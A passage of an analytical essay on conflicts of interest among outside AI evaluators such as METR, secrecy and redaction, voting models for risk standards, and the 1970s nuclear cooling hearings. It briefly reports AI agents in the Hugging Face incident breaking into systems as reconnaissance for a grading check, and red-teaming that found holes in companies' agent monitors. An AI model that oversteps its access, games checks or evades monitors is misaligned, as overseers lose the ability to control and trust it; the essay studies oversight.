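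Personal relationships raise similar doubts. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. The reply does not establish when OpenAI first approached him. Gyges compares METR with accounting firms, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest. He thinks that by that standard METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic altogether.

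### Free tokens and the next invitation

METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. In the Anthropic assessment, it used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gyges thinks METR could sell its tokens for many millions of dollars, though he is sure it never would. The tokens are a poor bribe because evaluators can't keep the tokens for themselves. But they make METR's research cheaper, and METR would have to find the money elsewhere if the companies stopped supplying them.

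Evaluators' need to be invited back is probably a stronger pressure. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Evaluators don't have to be threatened to understand that if these companies shut them out, they would lose their best source of evidence, and perhaps the donors and recruits that their access attracts.

Access also comes with conditions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help rival developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and tell readers where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers could not see all the evidence they would need to judge those conclusions.

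Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has trouble avoiding operational dependence, because it can't do this work unless Anthropic gives it access. Yet METR has published conclusions that Anthropic cannot have welcomed. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold. One such disagreement is modest evidence of independence, since METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

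### Company money in universities

Academics who never evaluate a model can still owe their careers to technology companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists who already hold views that suit it and then doesn't interfere with their work.

Suppose ten scientists study whether a technology is harmful, and five of them doubt it. A company gives grants to the five doubters. The grants help them publish more, win more promotions and train more students than the other five. Fifteen years later, a government looking for eminent experts finds mostly doubters, though the company never asked anyone to change their findings. This is a selection effect, so ending the company's funding would not change the scientists' opinions. A disclosure form might not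 reveal the funding, because some of them would have stopped taking it years before.

Companies can also steer attention. Coca-Cola funded research on the link between obesity and inactivity, which is real but doesn't involve sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in technology research. Facebook produced a study attributing political polarisation more to users' choices than to its algorithm, and several platforms funded or helped with research on nudging users to share less misinformation. An AI company could fund work on how people misuse chatbots and neglect work on how it trains them.

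Most of these examples come from social media, tobacco and food, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose them to illustrate an argument. They do not measure how much company money has changed academic research on loss of control. But they give good reason to expect the problem in AI, because the companies own the data. Unlike an oil company, which cannot stop scientists from measuring air temperature, an AI company can stop them from seeing how it trained a model or what the model did inside the company.

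Company money has also funded research on outside access. Google supported a report by RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, on how to give third parties secure access to frontier models. Google would be one of the companies granting that access. RUSI discloses the support and states that the report does not necessarily represent Google's views.

### What AEF-1 requires and what it misses

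Evaluators have written their own rules to deal with these conflicts. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, so an evaluator that gets more than a third of its revenue from company employees has had a leading part in setting the field's rules on conflicts.

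Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation, including any stake a rival developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist also covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

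In its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that embedded evaluators have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the companies, and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. It also asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Companies could redact evidence only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only for a limited time.

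Bak-Coleman published his first critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), two months later. It mapped the connections between the forum's members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move between all three. Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at a charity of this kind. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. His roles connect two evaluators rather than an evaluator and a company, but they suggest that twelve organisations may represent fewer than twelve independent opinions.

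Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable person who knew every detail of the conflicts would trust an assessment materially less. He thinks the whole network fails, and asks how people would feel if oil investors had funded the groups that inspect oil companies. The comparison is only partly fair, because oil investors seldom believe that oil will kill everyone, whereas some of these donors hold shares in AI companies and also fear what the companies are building. His map shows that the ties exist, but not whether they make an evaluator more lenient or more alarmed. He made it with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes.

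His second critique is more damaging because it deals with the wording of AEF-1. The question about employment is in the present tense, so it misses a job that ended last month or an offer for next month. METR correctly answered "No" for the evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic, but voluntarily disclosed the talks. The case therefore shows a flaw in the checklist, and METR deserves some credit for the disclosure. Scientific journals usually avoid this problem by also asking about recent years. *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

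Bak-Coleman's other main example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would still allow it to evaluate OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake had any effect, it might make Goodfire harder on OpenAI. But if Goodfire sat on a committee writing a common standard, the same stake would give it a reason to favour speed.

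Asking evaluators specifically about job talks, old employers and family seems safer than relying on AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, though evaluators can argue that the duty already covers these. People are bad at noticing their own bias, as the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment were.

More broadly, the evaluators say that they disclose their ties, control their conclusions and take no money that depends on the result. METR says it had more editorial independence in its *Frontier Risk Report* than in earlier work with the companies. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to judge what models can do. These are reasonable replies to the charge that companies buy verdicts, and none of Bak-Coleman's examples shows that a tie changed a finding. The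 replies are weaker as a defence of Cotra's premise, because disclosing that an evaluator wants a job at Anthropic lets readers distrust the report a little more but doesn't stop the evaluator from wanting the job.

### Removing the stake

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. Two contributors have made similar moves. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before he became head of a nonprofit concerned with AI auditing. Dean Ball was at a think tank when the paper appeared in January 2026 and was working for OpenAI by September.

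If former employees had to wait four years before assessing their old company, Benton could not assess Anthropic until August 2030, and METR, with about 35 staff, would lose some of its best-informed people. A ban on joining a company soon after evaluating it would lose much less knowledge. It would also address the hope of a job there, which tripled the outsider's cut-off in the calculation above. But some good candidates would refuse to become evaluators on those terms.

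Pooled funding keeps any single developer from rewarding an evaluator for a favorable report. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common AI Assessment Fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes that one body both accredit and fund evaluators. But if the companies' contributions rose with their revenue, evaluators as a group would still gain when the industry grew. That shared interest matters most when evaluators help write rules for the whole industry.

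If a public body assigned evaluators to AI companies, they would not have to please a company to be invited. The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI safety claims now rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Random assignment of auditors was among the changes that together made audits in Gujarat far more honest. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In Europe, draft rules under the AI Act would let the Commission demand access to model weights and every level of access that a developer gives its own staff, according to Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Evaluators working under that power would not need the company's goodwill to get access.

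Several American proposals would make outside verifiers only partly independent of developers. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers, and a pilot scheme in Connecticut will let the state approve up to five. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still choose and pay the verifier. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers lose their own money if they underestimate a danger. This could work well for accidents that an insurer can survive, but it does much less for a loss of control that kills everyone, because no insurer would be left to pay the claims.

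A rule from American cardiology may be more useful than any of these for a committee that writes standards. Two medical societies let experts with relevant company ties discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. Ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion also count as relevant. An AI standards committee could use the same rule to learn from former employees and evaluators without letting them decide how much delay is acceptable, though the remaining voters would need to understand the discussion.

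### Stakes that favour caution or openness

Some outside scientists have a stake in AI seeming dangerous. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about loss of control would lose standing if the danger proved small, and would probably find grants harder to get. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered money for research on tests of dangerous capabilities. Applicants did not have to conclude that models were dangerous, but few people would pay for such tests if everyone agreed that models were safe. LawZero's public funding also depends on governments believing that ordinary AI development is unsafe.

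This bias would push standards in the direction Cotra expects, for a reason she does not give. If a committee of AI safety specialists wrote stricter rules than the companies wanted, its members might be judging the risk more honestly because they have less to gain from speed. They might also be protecting their field. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that she would expect the world in general to agree that a "whole-number percent" risk of destroying civilisation is too high to accept for getting AI's benefits sooner. That implies a cut-off below 1 percent, close to the outsider's 0.8 percent in the model. Her view fits both Cotra's account and the selection effect, since people who accept more risk seldom found organisations to measure it.

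Evaluators' professional interests only partly favour caution, since they support standards with many tests but short delays. Evaluators gain from rules that require testing, and the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Vals AI, which all evaluate AI systems, signed the letter asking every frontier company to embed evaluators. A ban on new models would leave them with much less to test. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay motivated by fear of extinction, argues that evaluation became the AI safety community's main project and ended up helping the companies. As that complaint suggests, someone can want more checks on AI without wanting slower development.

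Other outsiders depend on freely available models. An academic who studies a model's internals needs its weights, and a rule against releasing them could end the research. These researchers therefore have a strong interest in some rules but not others. For example, Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit known for releasing open models, signed the letter on embedded evaluators, who would not harm her field.

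Sceptics have reputations to protect as well. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-writes *AI As a Normal Technology*, has argued for years that people exaggerate what AI can do, and would find it awkward to be wrong. He signed the same letter as Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose reputations depend on nearly the opposite view. Their agreement is better evidence for the evaluators' conditions than many more signatures from one side would be, but it is no evidence that they would agree on a risk cut-off.

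### Who comes closest to Cotra's description

Cotra's argument depends on people who would suffer from a loss of control, would gain little from faster AI development, and whose careers and wealth don't depend on the answer. AI safety nonprofits easily meet the first condition but meet the others to varying degrees. METR comes closer than Transluce on funding because it refuses money from AI companies and donations from their employees. But METR's staff could triple their incomes by moving to an AI company, where they already have friends.

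Academic machine-learning researchers vary more in their ties to companies. Some take company grants, do consulting work or own start-ups. Others have none of these ties, but their best students go to OpenAI and Anthropic every year. A professor near retirement with no shares or company funding would have few financial reasons to favour faster AI development, but may hope it leads to medical advances in time to help them.

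The public pays government scientists' salaries. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has counterparts in Canada, France and Singapore, and its critical report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that it is willing to embarrass a leading developer. But its staff can leave for industry, and their employer may want its country to win the AI race. The scientists at American federal organisations who saw less danger in nuclear energy had no shares in it, so the lack of a financial stake may not be enough to make scientists impartial.

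The best match is probably a scientist from a neighbouring field, such as computer security, statistics or the safety of aircraft and power stations, who has no AI funding and no wish to work in AI. Such a person could lose everything in a catastrophe, would gain from faster AI about as much as the average citizen, and would keep the same job if the danger proved imaginary. Groups that represent the public could add members who have similarly few ties. One such group is the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Bak-Coleman treats as an exception to the funding pattern he describes. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

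Companies now invite different outsiders from these. Anthropic's first evaluators are METR, SecureBio (a nonprofit that works on biological risks) and Accenture (a consulting firm). There is good reason to choose people who already know AI models well, but most of them learned about the models by working with the companies, being friends with their staff or hoping to join them. A statistician with none of these ties would start out knowing much less about how frontier models behave.

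## What outsiders need to know, and how much say they need

Cotra's fourth premise requires outside scientists to have both information about AI companies and a say in the standards. A statistician who has never worked with an AI company can have a firm view on how much risk is acceptable. But to turn that view into a workable rule, she would need to know how companies train their models, what their internal tests found and what has already gone wrong, and most of that is private. She would also need some way to make her view count when the people who know these things disagree with it.

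### What company researchers see

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names three subjects on which the public needs more evidence from inside the companies. The first is how models have misbehaved internally, and whether training may have suppressed signs of something worse. The second is whether a company's own agents could do serious harm undetected. The third is how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

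Inside information can change how people understand a well-known event. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they found that the break-in was reconnaissance for a grading check that OpenAI never ran. Hugging Face could see the intrusion, but it could hardly have worked out its purpose from its own servers.

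Company researchers also have gaps in their knowledge. They know little about their rivals, and Cotra writes that they learn about each other mainly from public documents, which leave out much of the practical detail. They also miss flaws in their own systems. METR's *Updates* says that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities, and that a similar exercise at OpenAI in October had a similar result. Some of the evidence is hard for anyone to interpret. Much of what Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that researchers on both sides were very unsure about it.

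### Why a company's word is not enough

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that an informed person can credibly tell someone with different aims only roughly what they know, if lying carries no penalty and the listener cannot check. The further apart the two sides' aims are, the rougher the information becomes.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its next model is on a scale from 0 to 10, and outsiders know only that every value is equally likely. The outsiders will set a delay, and they want one month for each point of danger. The company always wants a month less. If the outsiders believed the exact figure the company reported, a company whose model was at 6 would report 5. The outsiders would learn to add a month, the company would start subtracting two points, and soon the outsiders wouldn't believe any number it reported.

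Companies can honestly report "low" for anything under 7 and "high" for anything over it. Outsiders respond to "low" with a delay of 3.5 months, the average for that range, and to "high" with 8.5 months. A company at exactly 7 wants 6 months, which is halfway between the two delays, so it gains nothing by lying. Companies below 7 prefer the shorter delay and those above it prefer the longer one, so they have no reason to lie either.

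This leaves both sides worse off. A company at 1 gets a 3.5-month delay when it wanted none, and a company at 6.9 gets the same delay when the outsiders would have wanted almost 7 months. If the company wanted a delay at least 2.5 months shorter than the outsiders did, no report would be credible and the outsiders would have to set 5 months every time.

Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI had significantly sped up the company's research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.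 It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement did match its central estimate, and companies can have innocent reasons for simplifying public reports. Still, Anthropic's range extended above 2, and the public version gave readers only the more reassuring part of it.

### Publishing the evidence

Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the listener being unable to check. If the company at 1 could prove its figure with documents, it would show them to avoid the 3.5-month delay. Outsiders would then suspect that the companies showing nothing were worse than average, so the next safest company would show its documents too, and so on up the scale.

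Evidence transparency is an attempt to get closer to that situation. Cotra thinks the companies' current claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so she wants evaluators to produce new evidence as well as publish it. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but ideally would not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Her example is the Hugging Face report, which described its methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret its findings about as well as she can.

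Alternatively, evaluators can see private evidence and publish only a conclusion. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, calls this "evidence-laundering" in his notes on third-party risk assessment, though he doesn't mean the term as an insult. His test is whether a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state. Such a report can reassure people who trust the evaluator, but it gives outside scientists almost nothing to dispute. A committee member who has only the conclusion is in effect letting whoever wrote it decide her vote.

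Cotra would prefer to go much further. In *total research transparency would be nice* she describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Roughly, anyone could see whatever any AI researcher could see and run any experiment that a researcher could run. Model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data.

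Her reason comes from METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*. Every item in METR's questionnaire to the companies had to have an obvious link to the risk of misaligned models. METR could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said they did not, but it could not ask the companies to describe their training in detail, so it had no good way to find a danger it had not already thought of. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the answers, and new considerations came up as soon as they could talk to more of their peers. Under total research transparency, outsiders would not need to guess in advance which facts will matter.

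### Secrets, thieves and staff time

Cotra calls total research transparency "a very tall order". It would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and give away much of the American lead over China. Secrecy also matters for safety, because a company that publishes its training methods helps every other developer go faster. Anthropic gave METR this reason for its redactions, and an outsider who wants slower progress should take it seriously. Full openness is much easier to defend alongside an agreement that limits everyone's pace, as in the plan Cotra describes, than while developers are racing each other.

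Milder arrangements leave the company to decide what is secret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in predefined categories, and judges for itself what belongs in them. Better terms do not always give readers more, because an evaluator who sees more also has more that can be redacted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, and Anthropic redacted nothing. They had seen only the company's internal risk report. When METR got much deeper access for its November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence.

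*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that the company publish its redaction policy in advance. Outside reviewers without conflicts of interest would then see the redacted passages and state publicly whether the redactions hid key evidence of risk. This is a partial fix, since readers still would not have the evidence, but they would know how much they were missing.

Security is a stronger objection to giving more people access than to publishing conclusions. Anthropic points out that some of its safety information would be useful to malicious actors, and each outside organisation that holds such information gives them another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models, and that attackers later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An outside panel of forty professors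 would be harder to protect than an evaluator or an AI company, though neither incident shows that evaluators are less secure than AI companies.

The staff time is easier to estimate. Bot Mutiny estimates that METR's November assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks to cover one of METR's three subjects at one company. At the same rate, covering all three subjects at the five companies METR has worked with would take about eight people a full year. Doing this every quarter would take about 32 people, nearly all of METR's staff. The industry could easily afford this, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Finding enough qualified people who don't already work for an AI company looks harder than finding the money.

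Access may also give outsiders nothing they can use, a worry reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require a model's weights, as EconoTimes reported. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report* that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. This is understandable in a pilot that depended on goodwill, but people writing a common standard need those comparisons to know which company's methods work better.

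Evaluators could pressure secretive companies by giving them bad marks for whatever they withhold. Shlegeris thinks that if evaluators instead make their best guess, a company doing worse than they would guess is better off saying nothing, but that assuming the worst makes ratings less accurate and lets companies dismiss them. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible.

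A company can also avoid bad evidence by never looking for it, a risk that *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* acknowledges. Publication rules may make this worse by giving companies a reason not to run tests that could embarrass them. Outsiders who want to close the information gap therefore need some power to decide which tests companies run.

### A committee that votes

A hypothetical committee has to choose the highest probability of catastrophe a developer may accept. Seven members come from AI companies, and their preferred limits are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 percent. When two proposals are put to a vote, each member votes for the one closer to their own preference, and a simple majority decides.

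The committee will settle on 4 percent, the preference of the median member, who has as many colleagues wanting a lower figure as a higher one. The members at 4, 5, 6 and 7 would vote against a proposal to choose 3 percent instead, and the members at 1, 2, 3 and 4 would vote against 5 percent.

If two outsiders who both want 0.5 percent join, the committee has nine members, the fifth in order wants 3 percent, and the standard moves from 4 to 3 percent. With six such outsiders, the committee has thirteen members, the seventh in order wants 1 percent, and the standard moves to 1 percent. The outsiders would need eight seats, a majority, to get the 0.5 percent they want. But if two outsiders join and disagree, one preferring 0.5 percent and the other 8, they cancel out and the standard stays at 4 percent.

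In this example, it doesn't matter exactly how strict the outsiders are, as long as they are on the strict side. Two who wanted a limit of 0.001 percent would also move the standard only to 3 percent. So the large gap between employees' and outsiders' cut-offs in the earlier model need not change the rule much. The number of outsiders and the degree of disagreement among company members matter more. If all seven company members preferred 4 percent, two outsiders would change nothing. If three preferred 1 percent, one preferred 4 and three preferred 7, the same two outsiders would lower the standard from 4 to 1 percent. Cotra's prediction of "very different" standards is most plausible when company researchers disagree sharply and a few extra votes can change the result.

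The example also shows a drawback of Bengio's advice that safety-minded staff should leave. If the company members at 1 and 2 percent resign and lose their seats, the remaining five have a median of 5 percent. Adding two outsiders at 0.5 percent then brings the standard back to 4 percent, where it was before the resignations.

### Advice and vetoes

If the outsiders can speak but not vote, the standard stays at 4 percent unless they change somebody's mind. Persuading the member at 7 percent to accept 5 doesn't change the standard, but persuading the member at 4 percent to accept 3 lowers it to 3 percent, as much as two votes would have achieved. Advice can be powerful when the people in the middle are unsure of the facts, but it is much weaker when they know the facts and want to go faster than the outsiders do. They may also discount what the outsiders tell them, for the same reason that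 outsiders discount a company's claims, unless both can look at the same evidence.

How well a veto for every member protects a cautious minority depends on what happens when the committee fails to agree. Suppose there is then no standard, and the companies carry on at a risk of 10 percent. A member who prefers 7 percent will veto any limit below 4 percent, because it would be further from 7 than 10 is. The outsiders, who prefer 0.5 percent, can't credibly threaten to veto a limit of 7 percent, because they would get 10 percent instead. The committee ends up somewhere between 4 and 7 percent, depending on who makes the proposals and how well they bargain. Adding more outsiders doesn't help, and adding one who prefers 8 percent raises the strictest possible limit from 4 to 6 percent, because that person will veto anything lower.

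The table compares the three rules. The veto column assumes that failure to agree means a risk of 10 percent.

| Outsiders added to the seven | They only advise, and persuade nobody | Majority vote | Everyone has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 4% to 7% |
| Two at 0.5% | 4% | 3% | 4% to 7% |
| Six at 0.5% | 4% | 1% | 4% to 7% |
| One at 0.5%, one at 8% | 4% | 4% | 6% to 8% |

The result reverses if developers may not train a model until the committee agrees on a standard. Deadlock then means no new model and no risk. An outsider who prefers a limit of 0.5 percent would choose deadlock over any limit above 1 percent, so one such outsider can hold the standard to 1 percent or less. For now, deadlock would favour the fastest developer, because without a shared standard each company sets its own.

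Real committees argue about tests, deadlines and definitions rather than voting on a single number, and members trade concessions. Whoever picks the outsiders also has a good deal of control over the result. But the example still shows how much an outsider's influence depends on rules that Cotra's argument leaves open.

### Which combinations would be enough

Outsiders' votes have less effect than the table suggests if nobody they trust can check the companies' risk estimates. Suppose six outsiders win a limit of 1 percent, but the companies estimate their own models' risk at a third of what an unbiased reader of the evidence would conclude. A model that this reader would put at 3 percent then passes, so the effective standard is one that two outsiders could have won if the estimates had been unbiased. The outsiders don't all need to understand training methods to choose the limit, but someone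 they have good reason to trust, such as an embedded evaluator, needs to understand those methods well enough to check the estimates.

Well-informed outsiders may not need a vote if they differ from company researchers mainly over how large the danger is, as the radiation scientists did. Published evidence and good arguments could then move the members in the middle. Cotra writes only of having "outside voices in the room", which would be enough in this case. If the two groups differ mainly in how much risk they will accept for speed, as her point about incentives implies, the outsiders also need power over the decision. That means either a fair number of votes, mostly cast on the same side, or a rule that training waits until they agree.

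Even then, the companies must be unable to leave. If a standard is voluntary, each company has a veto whatever the committee's voting rules are, because it can refuse to sign or stop complying, just as Anthropic could revoke METR's access. In the example, a company whose leaders prefer a risk of 7 percent would rather leave than accept a limit of 1 percent if leaving returned the risk to the old 10 percent. Outsiders could therefore win every vote and still get a standard no stricter than the least cautious important company will tolerate, unless a government enforces it or the company would lose customers, staff or money by leaving.

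## What happened when outsiders joined safety decisions in other fields

In four American disputes, outsiders took part in a technical safety decision that a public body could enforce. They helped to tighten a rule for nuclear reactors slightly, barely changed the rules for genetic engineering, loosened the rules for AIDS drugs, and helped to persuade the government to stop funding some experiments on viruses. So outsiders can have enough knowledge and influence to change a standard, as Cotra's fourth premise requires, but they don't always make it more cautious. The AIDS activists stood to gain a great deal from speed, so her fifth premise could still hold for outsiders who gain little from it.

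### Emergency cooling for reactors

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both regulated and promoted American nuclear power. If a large pipe broke in a reactor, an emergency system was supposed to flood the core with water before the fuel melted. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested this on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, but nobody had expected this result. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, the AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

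The AEC already had a panel of experts from outside the government, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had asked for more safety research for years. But the AEC's annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million, partly because the AEC was putting money into a new type of reactor. After the Washington Post reported the failed tests in May 1971, the AEC's chairman called the White House budget office to ask it to restore the money, which he had never done before, and got $2 million, according to a longer history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

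In June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued interim rules without a hearing. The most important one required a plant's owner to show by calculation that the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, would stay below 2,300°F in an accident. Cladding can become brittle and shatter when it gets too hot. The AEC expected this rule to force some plants to cut their power by 2 to 8 percent.

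The Union of Concerned Scientists, then two years old, thought the rules were far too weak. It concluded that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in an accident, called the 2,300°F limit too high, and wanted no new operating licences until the problem was solved. Its members had little to gain from nuclear power beyond the electricity, and an accident could harm them like anyone else, though they did gain publicity and influence from the fight. The group's first report contained no new technical information, but it explained the problem in terms journalists could follow.

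The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened public hearings in January 1972. According to Ford and Kendall's *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974), the Union of Concerned Scientists served as the technical arm of sixty citizens' groups, and AEC employees made up the hearing board. The outsiders had no vote, but they could question the other side's witnesses, and they spent more than 50 of the first 122 days doing so. The AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) reports that participants also received well over 50,000 pages of documents, including internal memoranda that the AEC could have withheld.

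Some of the best evidence for the outsiders came from the AEC's own laboratories. Reactor manufacturers claimed that cladding would hold up to 2,700°F. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. A group there wrote to the AEC's head of regulation in December 1971. According to McGowan (1974), in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the Union later told a federal court that the group had called the 2,300°F limit inadequate in that letter. At the hearings, some witnesses from Oak Ridge and from Aerojet Nuclear, a company that did safety research for the AEC, disagreed with the AEC's staff, as did two of the staff's own members.

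These dissenters worked for the AEC or were funded by it, which gave them a reason to keep quiet. The surveys of nuclear scientists also found that those at national laboratories worried less about radiation than others did. But safety researchers may benefit when people doubt that a system is safe. The contractor in Idaho was about to lay off eight of the twelve researchers who supported the main cooling experiment unless more money arrived. Their stake in safety research conflicted with their employer's stake in building reactors.

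The final rule came in December 1973. As published in the Federal Register, it lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and capped oxidation at 17 percent of the cladding's thickness. Owners' calculations also had to allow for cladding that swelled or burst, which made the rule harder to meet. The three other interim criteria stayed, with some rewording.

It is hard to say how much of this the outsiders caused. The AEC's staff based the new limits on experiments with brittle cladding, and the AEC had already warned in its interim rules that such experiments might change the limit. Without the hearings, though, fewer people would have known about the doubts of the AEC's own experts, and the agency would have been under less pressure to act on them.

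The hearings took 125 days, and two and a half years passed between the interim and final rules. Reactors continued to operate and receive licences during that time. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts received a full-power licence in September 1972. McGowan's court upheld the licence, reasoning that scientists rarely agree unanimously and that requiring them to would substitute the Union's judgement for the AEC's. A request to shut down or slow twenty other reactors also failed. Robinson (1975), in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, noted that the vast majority of witnesses had supported the interim rules for the time being. The estimated power cuts of 2 to 8 percent came from the interim rules, which the AEC wrote before it heard the outsiders. It is less clear how much power was lost because of the final rule.

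The AEC changed a different rule much more. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a laboratory the AEC funded, argued in 1969 that the permitted releases of radiation from nuclear plants could cause thousands of cancers a year. They asked for a tenfold cut and later for no releases at all. Most experts thought they had greatly exaggerated the danger, but in June 1971 the AEC proposed design goals that would in effect cut the permitted releases about a hundredfold. The industry protested. But most plants already released less than 3 percent of the limit for liquids and less than 1 percent of the limit for gases, so this cut may have been easier to accept than a small change that limited how much power a reactor could produce.

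Later evidence suggests the cooling rule was stricter than it had to be, though nobody could have shown this at the time. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973) mentioned some evidence for looser calculations but called for more proof before the AEC relaxed any requirements. Two years later, a study committee quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (1975) found the data too limited to show convincingly that the rule was cautious enough. After years of delay, the test reactor in Idaho ran its first nuclear test of a large pipe break in December 1978. *ECCS Integrity Questioned* explains that the reactor's experiments measured how large the rule's safety margins were, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later considered ways to relax the rule.

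The hearings may have changed the regulator more than the rule. They damaged the Atomic Energy Commission's credibility, and in 1974 Congress split the commission into one agency to develop nuclear power and another to regulate it. Critics had long wanted the split, but so did people who hoped a separate agency would license plants faster during the energy crisis.

### Genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts

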